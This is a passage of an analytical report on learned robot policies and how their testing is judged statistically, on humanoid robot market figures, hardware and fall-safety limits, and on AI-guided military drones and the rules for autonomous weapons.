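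Better equipment and more consistent demonstrations made more difference. When the team removed the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, which makes a 4 mm clearance almost impossible. The original demonstrations came from a program that realigned the peg at the entrance to the hole. It nearly always succeeded, but its demonstrations trained the policy to respond to similar images with different movements. Another program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time at 5 mm. When the team used only this program's successful attempts, c fell to 1.27 mm.

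This work was done entirely in simulation, and the charger test complicates its findings a little. In that test, the largest backbone helped most with lining up and inserting the plug, so interpreting the same images better may also lower the limit. Factories handle many such jobs more cheaply by fixing the parts in a known position and using a conventional controller, which needs no demonstrations.

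### What twenty successes in a row can prove

Robot developers usually test a policy 10 to 20 times per task. Suppose it succeeds in all of 20 independent trials. The reasoning for a fleet without deaths also applies here. The lowest success rate p that still leaves a 5% chance of this record satisfies

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

If a robot succeeds in all of 20 trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is at least 86%, so it could still fail once in every seven attempts. With 15 trials, the number Wu and colleagues used for each task and robot, the lower bound for a perfect record is 82%. For the 9 successes out of 10 with the charger, it is only 61%.

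To establish a 99% success rate, a robot needs 299 successes without a failure. This is feasible, unlike driving the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure road deaths. At just under two minutes per attempt, 299 attempts with the charger would take about nine and a half hours, plus the time to put the charger back. But the result would cover only one task, one robot, one version of the policy and one set of surroundings. Meeting the same standard for all 100 of LingBot-VLA's tasks on each of four types of robot would take nearly 120,000 trials.

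A test result may no longer hold when the surroundings change. In the charger test, the team moved the charger by up to 16 cm, turned it by about 30 degrees or moved the power strip, and the best policy's success rate dropped from 90% to 53%. A customer's kitchen differs from the laboratory by much more than that. Adapting the policy to the kitchen with new demonstrations will probably raise its success rate, but someone has to test the new version, as with any update to learned software.

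Success rates also leave out what happens when the robot fails. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time is unsafe if it breaks a glass in the other 1%, while one that puts a quarter of the shoes on the wrong shelf may be safe. Testers therefore need to count harmful failures separately, and these are harder to rule out. If a household robot completes 299 trials without hurting anyone or breaking anything, the result is still compatible with harm in 1% of attempts, which at 50 tasks a day would mean an accident every two days on average.

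A company that wants to sell robots to thousands of homes can't run hundreds of trials in each, but it can treat each home as one trial. If it picks 20 homes at random from those it wants to serve and the robot meets the required standard in all of them, the company can be 95% confident that the robot would meet it in at least 86% of such homes. The company would learn almost nothing about other homes from a thousand good runs in a single demonstration flat. The calculation assumes that every home gets the same policy, or at least the same procedure for adapting it, so a major update would require another sample of homes.

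## Humanoid robots: forecasts, hardware limits and safety near people

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms. Most walk on two legs, though some roll on wheels. Their makers argue that factories, warehouses and homes already suit the human body, so a machine of the same shape could work there without costly changes. Investors have put billions of dollars into this idea. It will work only if the robots can keep their balance, handle objects about as well as a person does, and do both near people without hurting them.

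### Counting humanoids

Published totals for humanoid robots in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts about 7,000 sales in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The Swiss bank UBS puts shipments at about 18,600, according to Wallstreetcn's *UBS* (2026).

Much of the gap comes from what each total includes. IFR counts only full-size humanoids, taller than 140 cm, that suppliers intend for commercial use beyond research and entertainment. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains that IFR leaves out consumer and military robots but does not require legs. UBS's total includes roughly 5,000 robots each from the Chinese makers Unitree and AgiBot, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026). CGTN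 (2026) cites the research firm IDC as saying that only 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 robots were full-size. Unitree's main model, the G1, is about 130 cm tall. If nearly all of Unitree's robots were that small, height alone would explain almost 9,000 of the 11,600 robots that separate the two totals. IFR also probably misses some robots because it relies on a sample of suppliers and does not scale its figures up to the whole industry.

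Other totals for 2025 depend on similar choices. The research firm Omdia counts about 13,000 shipments, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Interact Analysis counts robots produced rather than shipped and gets more than 20,000, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026).

All the counts show a steep rise in shipments in 2026. IDC counted close to 25,000 in the first half of the year, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. The table compares forecasts for the whole year with these counts. It uses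 IDC's count for the forecasts from UBS and from Bank of America, whose forecast Reuters reports, and the forecasters' own counts for the other two.

| Forecast for 2026 | Robots | Shipped in first half | Still needed in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 30,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | 50,000 | 22,000 | 28,000 |
| TechNode | 60,000 | 19,100 | 40,900 |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 25,000 | 65,000 |

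UBS's forecast is almost certainly too low. One of the bank's analysts had already called it conservative in Yicai Global's *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry*. For Bank of America's forecast to be right, the second-half total would have to be 2.6 times that of the first half. If the two halves were equal, the year's total would be about 50,000 humanoids, far fewer than the more than 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026).

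### How many of them work

Most of these robots are not used for paid work. IDC estimates that 70% of first-half shipments went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The other 30%, about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, compared with 16%, about 3,000 robots, in 2025.

That 2025 figure is less than half of IFR's 7,000, even though IFR tries to exclude robots for research and entertainment. This is probably because IFR classifies robots by the supplier's intended use. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies gathering data had bought many of the robots. According to IFR's release, most current applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

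In Counterpoint's breakdown for early 2026, 13% of shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, together about 4,000 robots. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops. Including these brings Counterpoint's total close to IDC's. TechNode instead puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but that category may include robots that companies hire out to dance at events, a use that shows little about whether a robot can replace labour.

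Even 7,500 is a generous estimate of how many humanoids do useful work, because it includes pilots. Bieller says carmakers' pilots typically use fewer than 100 robots per plant. The UBS analyst in Yicai Global's article prefers to track repeat purchases. This is a better test because a company may buy one humanoid out of curiosity but is unlikely to buy fifty more for that reason.

Forecasts for later years vary even more. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast more than 510,000 shipments a year by 2030. By October, IDC had raised this to more than 750,000. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis does not expect a commercial turning point until after 2032, and forecasts just over 700,000 robots a year for real-world uses by 2035. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production use in factories or supply chains through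 2028. These forecasts can all be right if laboratories, schools and entertainers keep buying most of the robots.

### Tesla's Optimus

In March 2025, Elon Musk told employees that he hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. Omdia estimates Tesla's 2025 total at 150, the same as for the American makers Figure and Agility Robotics, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026). Musk aimed to build 50,000 Optimus robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2027, according to UBS.

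Tesla only began building Optimus on a production line in the last quarter of 2026. On the company's October earnings call, Musk said Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. If output rose steadily from zero at the start of October 2026 to that rate a year later, Tesla would have built about 33,000 robots by the end of December, well short of 50,000. Musk also said growth would be slow at first, so the real number is probably far lower.

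With the same steady climb in production, Tesla would build about 750,000 robots in 2027, so that year's target of 500,000 is arithmetically possible. But Sellers reports that Musk expects to start selling Optimus to other companies only around the end of 2027, so Tesla would have to use or store nearly all 500,000 itself.

### Motors, hands, batteries and computers

Actuators and hands make up most of a humanoid's cost. UBS attributes 27% of the cost to linear actuators (which push and pull), 24% to rotary actuators (which turn joints) and 19% to the hands.

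An electric motor is efficient when it spins fast with little torque, but a robot's joints must turn slowly with a lot of torque, so most designs put a gearbox between them. If an arm holds a 10 kg box 60 cm from the shoulder, the shoulder must supply 59 newton-metres of torque, ignoring the arm's own weight. With a 100:1 gearbox, the motor supplies 0.59 newton-metres. With a 10:1 gearbox, it supplies 5.9 newton-metres, which takes ten times the current and produces a hundred times as much heat in the same motor.

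A high gear ratio makes a robot less safe near people. The inertia of the motor's spinning parts, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the ratio, so the 10:1 gearbox multiplies it by 100 and the 100:1 gearbox by 10,000. An arm with high gearing is therefore hard to push aside and hits harder when it runs into someone. A designer can use a larger motor and lower gearing, but then the legs have to carry the extra weight.

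Hands are harder still, because they need many small, strong actuators in little space. Roland Siegwart, a robotics professor at ETH Zurich quoted by UBS, said in 2025 that the dexterity a useful household robot needs seemed unlikely in the foreseeable future. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, predicts in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He repeats this prediction in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026).

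Brooks explained his reasoning in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which register pressure, vibration and the first signs of slipping. Many developers train robots on videos of people at work, but video does not record how hard those people grip things. He argued that more video cannot make up for this missing data, and that developers would need robot hands with touch sensors and large amounts of data from them.

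Makers have started to address the first part. Figure says the fingertips of its Figure 03 robot can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams, but a robot also needs to learn what to do with the signal. The learned policies described earlier complicate Brooks's argument a little, since some of them plug in a charger using mainly cameras, though slowly and not always successfully. His argument also matters less in a warehouse, where a robot that only moves plastic boxes by their edges can be useful with very simple hands. Brooks has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots.

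Batteries limit how long a humanoid can work. For its 2022 Optimus prototype, Tesla gave a 2.3 kWh battery and a power draw of about 100 W when sitting and 500 W when walking briskly. Suppose that in an eight-hour shift such a robot walks or lifts for six hours at 500 W and stands by for two at 100 W:

6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2 kWh

If the robot keeps 10% of its battery in reserve, it can use about 2.1 kWh, which lasts roughly two-thirds of the shift. Charging at 2 kW would supply the missing 1.1 kWh in a little over half an hour. A larger battery would avoid the charging break but add about 6 kg, assuming 200 watt-hours per kilogram. The limit may not matter in a factory that can schedule breaks or swap batteries. It is a bigger problem for a robot that lifts heavy loads all day, because it uses more energy.

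On-board computers have improved much faster than batteries. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer, performs up to 275 trillion operations a second. Its successor, Jetson Thor, which went on sale in 2025, reaches 2,070 trillion, but part of this gain comes from counting operations on 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. On 8-bit numbers, Thor is about four times as fast as Orin.

Memory bandwidth, the bottleneck in Tesla's Hardware 3, rose only from 205 GB a second on Orin to 273 on Thor. For a policy with 4 GB of weights, that raises the limit from 51 runs a second to 68. Thor can also draw up to 130 W, more than the whole 2022 prototype did when sitting. At that power, it would use about 1 kWh over a shift, nearly half the battery.

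Walking has also improved quickly. IDC noted significant technical advances between the 2025 and 2026 humanoid half-marathons in Beijing, and DW reports that robots outran the human runners. But a half-marathon doesn't test whether a robot can handle objects, so it provides little evidence that the robot could do a factory job. Hands, touch and energy storage have improved much more slowly.

### Why an emergency stop can be dangerous

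When somebody presses the emergency stop on an ordinary robot arm, the controller cuts the power and brakes clamp the joints. The arm stays where it is because it is bolted to the floor. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture, so it collapses if they lose power. Locking its joints does not solve the problem, because a rigid robot that is leaning too far still falls over.

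The energy of the fall depends on the robot's mass m and the height h of its centre of mass. For a 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m,

E = mgh = 70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 J

If such a robot is 1.8 m tall and topples without bending from a lean of 5 degrees, it hits the floor about 1.3 seconds later, with its head moving at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). A small robot is much less dangerous. Unitree's G1, which weighs about 35 kg, would release a little over a third as much energy. The safety of crowds standing around small dancing robots is therefore little evidence that full-size ones are safe.

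A robot can instead sit or kneel before it cuts its power. But this requires its motors, sensors and software to work for another second or two, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. Moving before shutting down can also hurt somebody, as it did when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. A humanoid that sits down quickly might land on a worker crouching behind it. A robot may also recover from a stumble by stepping into the person next to it.

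### Rules for sharing a workspace

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, to include guidance on robots that work near people. That guidance had been in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. Two of the methods described in the revised standard show why humanoids are difficult to make safe around people.

One way to keep people and moving robots apart is to make the robot stop before an approaching person can reach it. The minimum distance therefore includes the person's speed multiplied by the time the robot needs to detect them and stop. Safety engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If an arm stops within half a second, the person covers 0.8 m. If a humanoid takes two seconds to stop by sitting down, the person covers 3.2 m, before any allowance for the robot's own movement or for sensor errors. In a narrow aisle, people would often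 come closer than this, so the humanoid would be stopped for much of the time.

The other method allows contact but limits its force. For the chest, the guidance sets a limit of 140 newtons for steady pressure and twice that for a brief impact. It treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the energy of the largest permitted impact is

E = F²/(2k) = 280²/50,000 ≈ 1.6 J

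A falling 70 kg robot has almost 400 times as much energy as the limit for contact with the chest. Even if only 1% of that energy reached someone's chest, it would be about four times the limit. These limits mark the onset of pain rather than injury, so exceeding them does not necessarily mean serious harm. But if the robot could fall on someone, controlling its arms gently is not enough to make the whole robot comply with the limits.

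ISO is therefore working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It is still a draft, so buyers cannot yet ask for a balancing robot certified to a finished standard for such machines. IFR lists safety standards among the main obstacles to wider use, along with high costs and a weak business case.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It requires manufacturers to assess their machines' risks and meet general safety requirements. An outside body must check certain machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. A humanoid might need this check if it uses a learning system to detect people, but not if it uses a conventional laser scanner. It is less clear how the rule applies to a network that stops learning before the robot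 goes on sale. Because no standard for balancing robots is finished, a manufacturer must also develop more of its own argument that the risk of a fall is acceptable, much as a robotaxi company does in a safety case.

### Three metres, or no cage

In his 2025 essay, Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 m from a full-size walking robot. He predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to work close to people through 2035 "without new types of mechanical systems". That condition makes the prediction harder to refute, because a lighter or softer robot that proved safe might count as a new type of system. But the energy and stopping-distance calculations support his advice for present designs.

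Agility Robotics plans to ship Digit 5, a new version of its humanoid robot, in 2027 and says it will work without a safety cage. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the robot will detect people and adjust its movements. A supervisor will carry a pendant that can stop it, and equipment from FORT Robotics will give the robot information beyond what its own sensors collect.

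The external equipment compensates for the robot's cameras, which cannot see a person approaching from behind a shelf. The pendant is less convincing as protection against a fall, because a person needs a second or so to notice the problem and press the button, and by then the robot may have almost reached the floor. Neither measure prevents a fall, so Agility still has to show that Digit 5 falls very rarely or only where nobody is standing.

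The larger the fleet, the more rarely each robot must fall. If each robot fell once in 10,000 hours on average and 500 robots worked 16 hours a day, the fleet would average four falls every five days. A single robot on the same schedule would average almost two years between falls, so a successful pilot with only a few robots would give little warning of the problem.

Other makers design the robot's body to reduce the danger. 1X says its home robot NEO weighs about 30 kg, which would cut the energy of a fall to around 250 J. A wheeled base with a heavy battery near the floor can stay upright without power, and Brooks's safety prediction applies only to walking robots. But wheeled robots usually can't climb stairs, and climbing stairs is one of the better reasons to build a humanoid.

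### Plans and deployments

Recent agreements mention thousands of humanoids, but the work completed so far is much smaller.

| Robot and customer | Work completed | Announced plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit at GXO, a logistics company | More than 100,000 boxes moved at one warehouse | |
| Agility's Digit at Schaeffler, a German parts maker | About 25,000 boxes moved | |
| Figure 02 at BMW | More than 90,000 metal parts loaded in 11 months | None; Figure has retired the robots |
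| Apptronik's Apollo at GXO | Joint trials | Up to 1,000 robots over four years |
| Humanoid's robots at Schaeffler | | 1,000–2,000 robots by 2032 |

The figures for completed work come from Sellers, who notes that each deployment involved one task in one controlled area. If the BMW robots worked 21 days a month, they loaded about 390 parts a day. Agility reports that Digit's "operational accuracy" at Schaeffler is roughly 98%. If all of the other 2% needed attention, staff had to step in about 500 times for 25,000 boxes.

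Trials are also expensive. Agility charges about $500,000 for its trial programme, while the average humanoid shipped in early 2026 brought in about $29,600. Agility's robot, Digit, is not an average humanoid, but the comparison suggests that cheaper robots alone would not make it cheap to put them to work.

GXO's agreement with Apptronik to deploy up to 1,000 humanoid robots is conditional. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that expanded trials will begin in 2027 and test safety, security and technical requirements. The companies intend to start deployment in North America late that year if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety. Because GXO may deploy none, a forecaster should not count these robots as orders.

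Schaeffler's plan with the British company Humanoid has a more definite start date. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* reports a first phase from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites, with box handling at one and tests of near-full-scale operations at the other. Humanoid estimates a total of 1,000–2,000 robots, and the companies have not disclosed the contract's value.

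Under a separate five-year agreement, Schaeffler would also become Humanoid's preferred supplier of joint actuators, and Humanoid expects to buy at least a million. If each robot needs 30, a million actuators would supply about 33,000 robots, more than 16 times the largest number planned for Schaeffler's own factories. The expected purchases therefore depend on Humanoid finding many other customers.

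Evidence of factory demand is stronger in China. Counterpoint Research reports that UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. UBTECH delivered roughly 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, so it would need to ship about 4,000 in the second half to meet that target.

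## Military drones with on-board target recognition

Unlike factory robots, military drones have to work where an enemy is trying to make them fail. In Ukraine, radio jamming has led both sides to develop drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. People often call such machines "killer robots" without distinguishing three abilities for which the evidence is quite different: navigating without satellite signals, following a target that a person has chosen, and choosing a target on their own.

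### Why jamming created the demand

Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video to a pilot and receive steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting strong noise on the same frequencies. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the American research institute CSIS, armies put portable jammers around valuable equipment, so pilots often lose control just as the drone approaches its target. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link can delay the pilot's commands by two to three seconds, while a truck at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 m.

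A computer on the drone can steer the last part of the flight without any link to its operator. Drones that trail an optical fibre also resist jamming, but they have drawbacks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

Cheap cameras and processors made on-board guidance affordable for a machine that usually flies once. Ukrainian developers train small models that do narrow tasks and run on inexpensive chips. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100, including the camera. Suppose a drone costs $500 and 15% of drones hit their targets, so each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate above 18%. An army therefore has good reason to buy such modules even if their makers greatly exaggerate how well they work.

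In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

### Navigating without satellite signals

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, some drones estimate their position by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Euromaidan Press, which interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, reports that Ukraine uses this method for both short flights and strikes deep inside Russia. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told the site that Russian drones use optical navigation too. The method can fail when there is snow on the ground but not in the stored pictures.

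CSIS's account of the long-range drones relies partly on an unnamed industry representative, because Ukrainian officials would not discuss the technology. But these drones regularly cross a belt of jammers about 60 km wide along the Russian border, which would be hard to do with satellite navigation alone.

A drone can navigate by itself while a person still controls the attack. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but CSIS says an operator mainly controls the final approach.

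### Following a target that a person has chosen

The pilot of such a drone selects a target in the video and hands over control to software, which keeps the drone on course. NPR reports that The Fourth Law's system takes over for the last 500 m. Another drone, the Bumblebee, can still hit its target after losing its pilot's signal, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times. Stepanenko says Russian drones can increasingly pursue a target that an operator has set. Russia and Ukraine have both worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

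These sources leave little doubt that both armies use this ability. It is much less clear how well it works.

| Figure | What it describes | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | Missions with small, low-cost piloted drones that succeed | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| 30–50% | The same for highly skilled operators | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| 70–80% | Attacks that succeed with autonomous navigation | CSIS |
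| Over 80% | Software's certainty when it identifies Russian targets | The founder of its maker, Lancelot Systems |

CSIS says autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. This is true if the success rate starts at 20%, the top of the range CSIS gives for ordinary drones in its summary. For a pilot who already succeeds half the time, a rise to 75% only multiplies the rate by 1.5. The main benefit may be that armies can use less experienced pilots, who CSIS says can learn to operate such drones in a day or less.

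The rates come from a study based on interviews, not from a controlled comparison, and they may count different sets of flights. Suppose 40 of 100 drones are lost before their pilots find a target. If software guides the other 60 and 75% of them hit, that makes 45 hits per 100 launches, which would still be a large improvement on 10–15%. In CSIS's account, a "hit" means landing within a reasonable radius of the target, which may damage a tank without destroying it.

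Makers' claims need more caution. The Fourth Law's chief, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but a hit rate of 10% can rise at most tenfold. Lancelot's figure measures the software's certainty, which can be high even when its answer is wrong, so it is not a hit rate. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. Manufacturers told CSIS that their systems could hit fast-moving vehicles, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

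### Choosing a target without a person

In March 2025, CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack and that drones typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. Euromaidan Press later reached a similar conclusion, although one Ukrainian drone developer told it that both sides already had this capability but did not use it widely.

Reports from 2026 describe something closer to full autonomy. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites analysts who told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets after being launched towards an area. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes said that Ukraine could send hundreds of them to an area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they found them. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*,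 a Ukrainian expert likewise describes drones that search for and identify a target after losing contact with the operator, though he thinks armies will need operators for years.

Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports a Russian drone designer's claim that the Hornet, a drone used by Ukraine's armed forces, has no "smart AI", only preset programs for navigation and object recognition. He has a reason to belittle an enemy weapon. Even if he is right, a simple program that attacks the first military truck it recognises still selects a target that no person has chosen.

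Some Ukrainian drones therefore probably chose individual vehicles by themselves in 2026. Nobody has published a count of such attacks. Video of a strike does not show whether an operator approved it, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

### The Libya report

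Claims that a drone had already hunted people by itself date from March 2021, when a UN panel of experts published a report on the war in Libya. The report said that a year earlier, forces allied with the Tripoli government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

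The report described what the weapon was programmed to do, but did not identify an attack in which the drone had selected its own target. Many headlines nevertheless called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The words "remotely engaged" could even suggest that a person was in control. The maker's chief executive later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button, though he had an interest in denying the story. The report is reasonable evidence that somebody used the Kargu-2 in Libya, but weak evidence that the drone chose whom to attack.

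### Within years, not decades

In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They wrote that such weapons would be feasible in practice, if not legally, "within years, not decades". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria.

If the analysts are right about the Hornet, the forecast came true for attacks on vehicles within 11 years. Even if they are wrong, the forecast has not yet failed, because "decades" means at least 20 years. There is no comparable evidence of drones that search for people by themselves. The letter also predicted only that the weapons would be feasible, and a feasible weapon is much easier to build than a reliable one.

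A broad definition of autonomous weapons would make the forecast too easy to meet, because Israel's Harpy, which predates the letter, can search an area for radar transmitters and dive into one without an operator's approval. A cheap camera can now guide an attack on an object that emits no signal. The letter also predicted that autonomous weapons would become cheap enough to mass-produce, and a guidance module for $100 or less supports that prediction.

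### Why safety is so hard to show

People who test a civilian robot usually assume that conditions in service will resemble those in the test, but an enemy deliberately makes them different. Suppose a recogniser misses 1% of tanks in a test because of an unusual paint pattern. If the enemy finds out and paints every tank that way, the recogniser may miss nearly all of them. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both already use inflatable tanks and other decoys. Stepanenko says Russia also changed the look of its aircraft with paint and tyres after Ukraine's Spiderweb drone attack on its air bases.

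Camouflage can also endanger civilians. If targeting software misses camouflaged trucks, its developer can lower the certainty it requires before an attack, but the software will then mistake more civilian trucks for military ones.

How often a drone mistakes a civilian truck for a military one depends on where it flies. Suppose its recogniser flags 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a road with ten of each, it flags on average nine military trucks and 0.2 civilian ones. In an area with ten military and 1,000 civilian trucks, it flags on average nine military trucks and 20 civilian ones. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing what traffic to expect as well as how the recogniser performed in tests.

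In wartime, developers also change the software faster than anyone can test it thoroughly. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, detects drones and missiles. When a new Russian weapon appears, Zvook's team takes about a week to collect recordings for training and then updates the sensors remotely. Showing that an attack drone's error rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 error-free trials, or a month at 100 realistic trials a day. If the drone's software changed as often as Zvook's, the developer would release about four more versions in that month. An army that is losing soldiers every day may reasonably refuse to wait, but it would then be using a weapon with an unknown error rate.

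Wartime use does not reliably supply the missing evidence. An attack drone usually destroys itself, jamming may cut off its video before impact, and the enemy often controls the place where it lands. Units also have more reason to publish successful strikes than mistakes. After a robotaxi crash, by contrast, police can inspect the car and investigators can demand its recordings.

Even perfect recognition would not make every attack lawful. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and not to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A recogniser may correctly label a military truck without detecting that its crew is surrendering or that a school bus is stuck behind it. It also has no information about how important the truck is to the battle.

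A commander can make some of these judgements in advance by restricting the area, the time and the kinds of target. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Such limits become less reliable on longer flights. A drone that travels 160 km at 100 km/h arrives more than an hour and a half after launch, and refugees may have entered the area by then. The expert in UNN's article warns that an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

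### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out US policy on these weapons. Its latest published version, which appears to be from January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

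The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and more testing after software changes. These requirements address the right problems, but the Pentagon itself judges whether its evidence meets them.

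A drone that follows a truck its pilot picked is semi-autonomous under these definitions. The Hornet is harder to classify. If a commander launches it at "supply trucks on this road", one could argue either that the commander has selected a specific group of targets or that the drone selects the truck. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for an update.

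Separate guidance on how US forces select targets, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. The official's statement describes current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating its directive.

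### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Before the November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules should be binding.

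The conference ended on 21 November with another compromise, which gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding treaty remains possible. The mandate is a modest advance because countries have agreed to draft something, but they still disagree about whether it should be binding.

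### A treaty or existing law?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. The UN human rights office adds that unless countries ban autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them. Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the expert group, told Reuters (2026) that technology could overtake the talks if countries wait.

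Opponents can reply that existing law already covers these weapons. A commander who launches a drone that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers breaks the law whether or not the drone uses AI. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the United States said that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible conduct, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. A treaty written now might also restrict useful defences, such as a drone that intercepts other drones faster than a person can approve each attack.

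A ban on drones that attack without human approval would be difficult to verify, because they may differ from drones that wait for approval only in a software setting. This is also a problem for existing law, since a court would need to know who chose the target.

Campaigners suggested in 2021 that willing countries could agree on a treaty among themselves, as they did with anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, though it might make the weapons less acceptable. Its members might leave when they feel threatened. Five European countries that border Russia withdrew from the mine treaty after the invasion of Ukraine.

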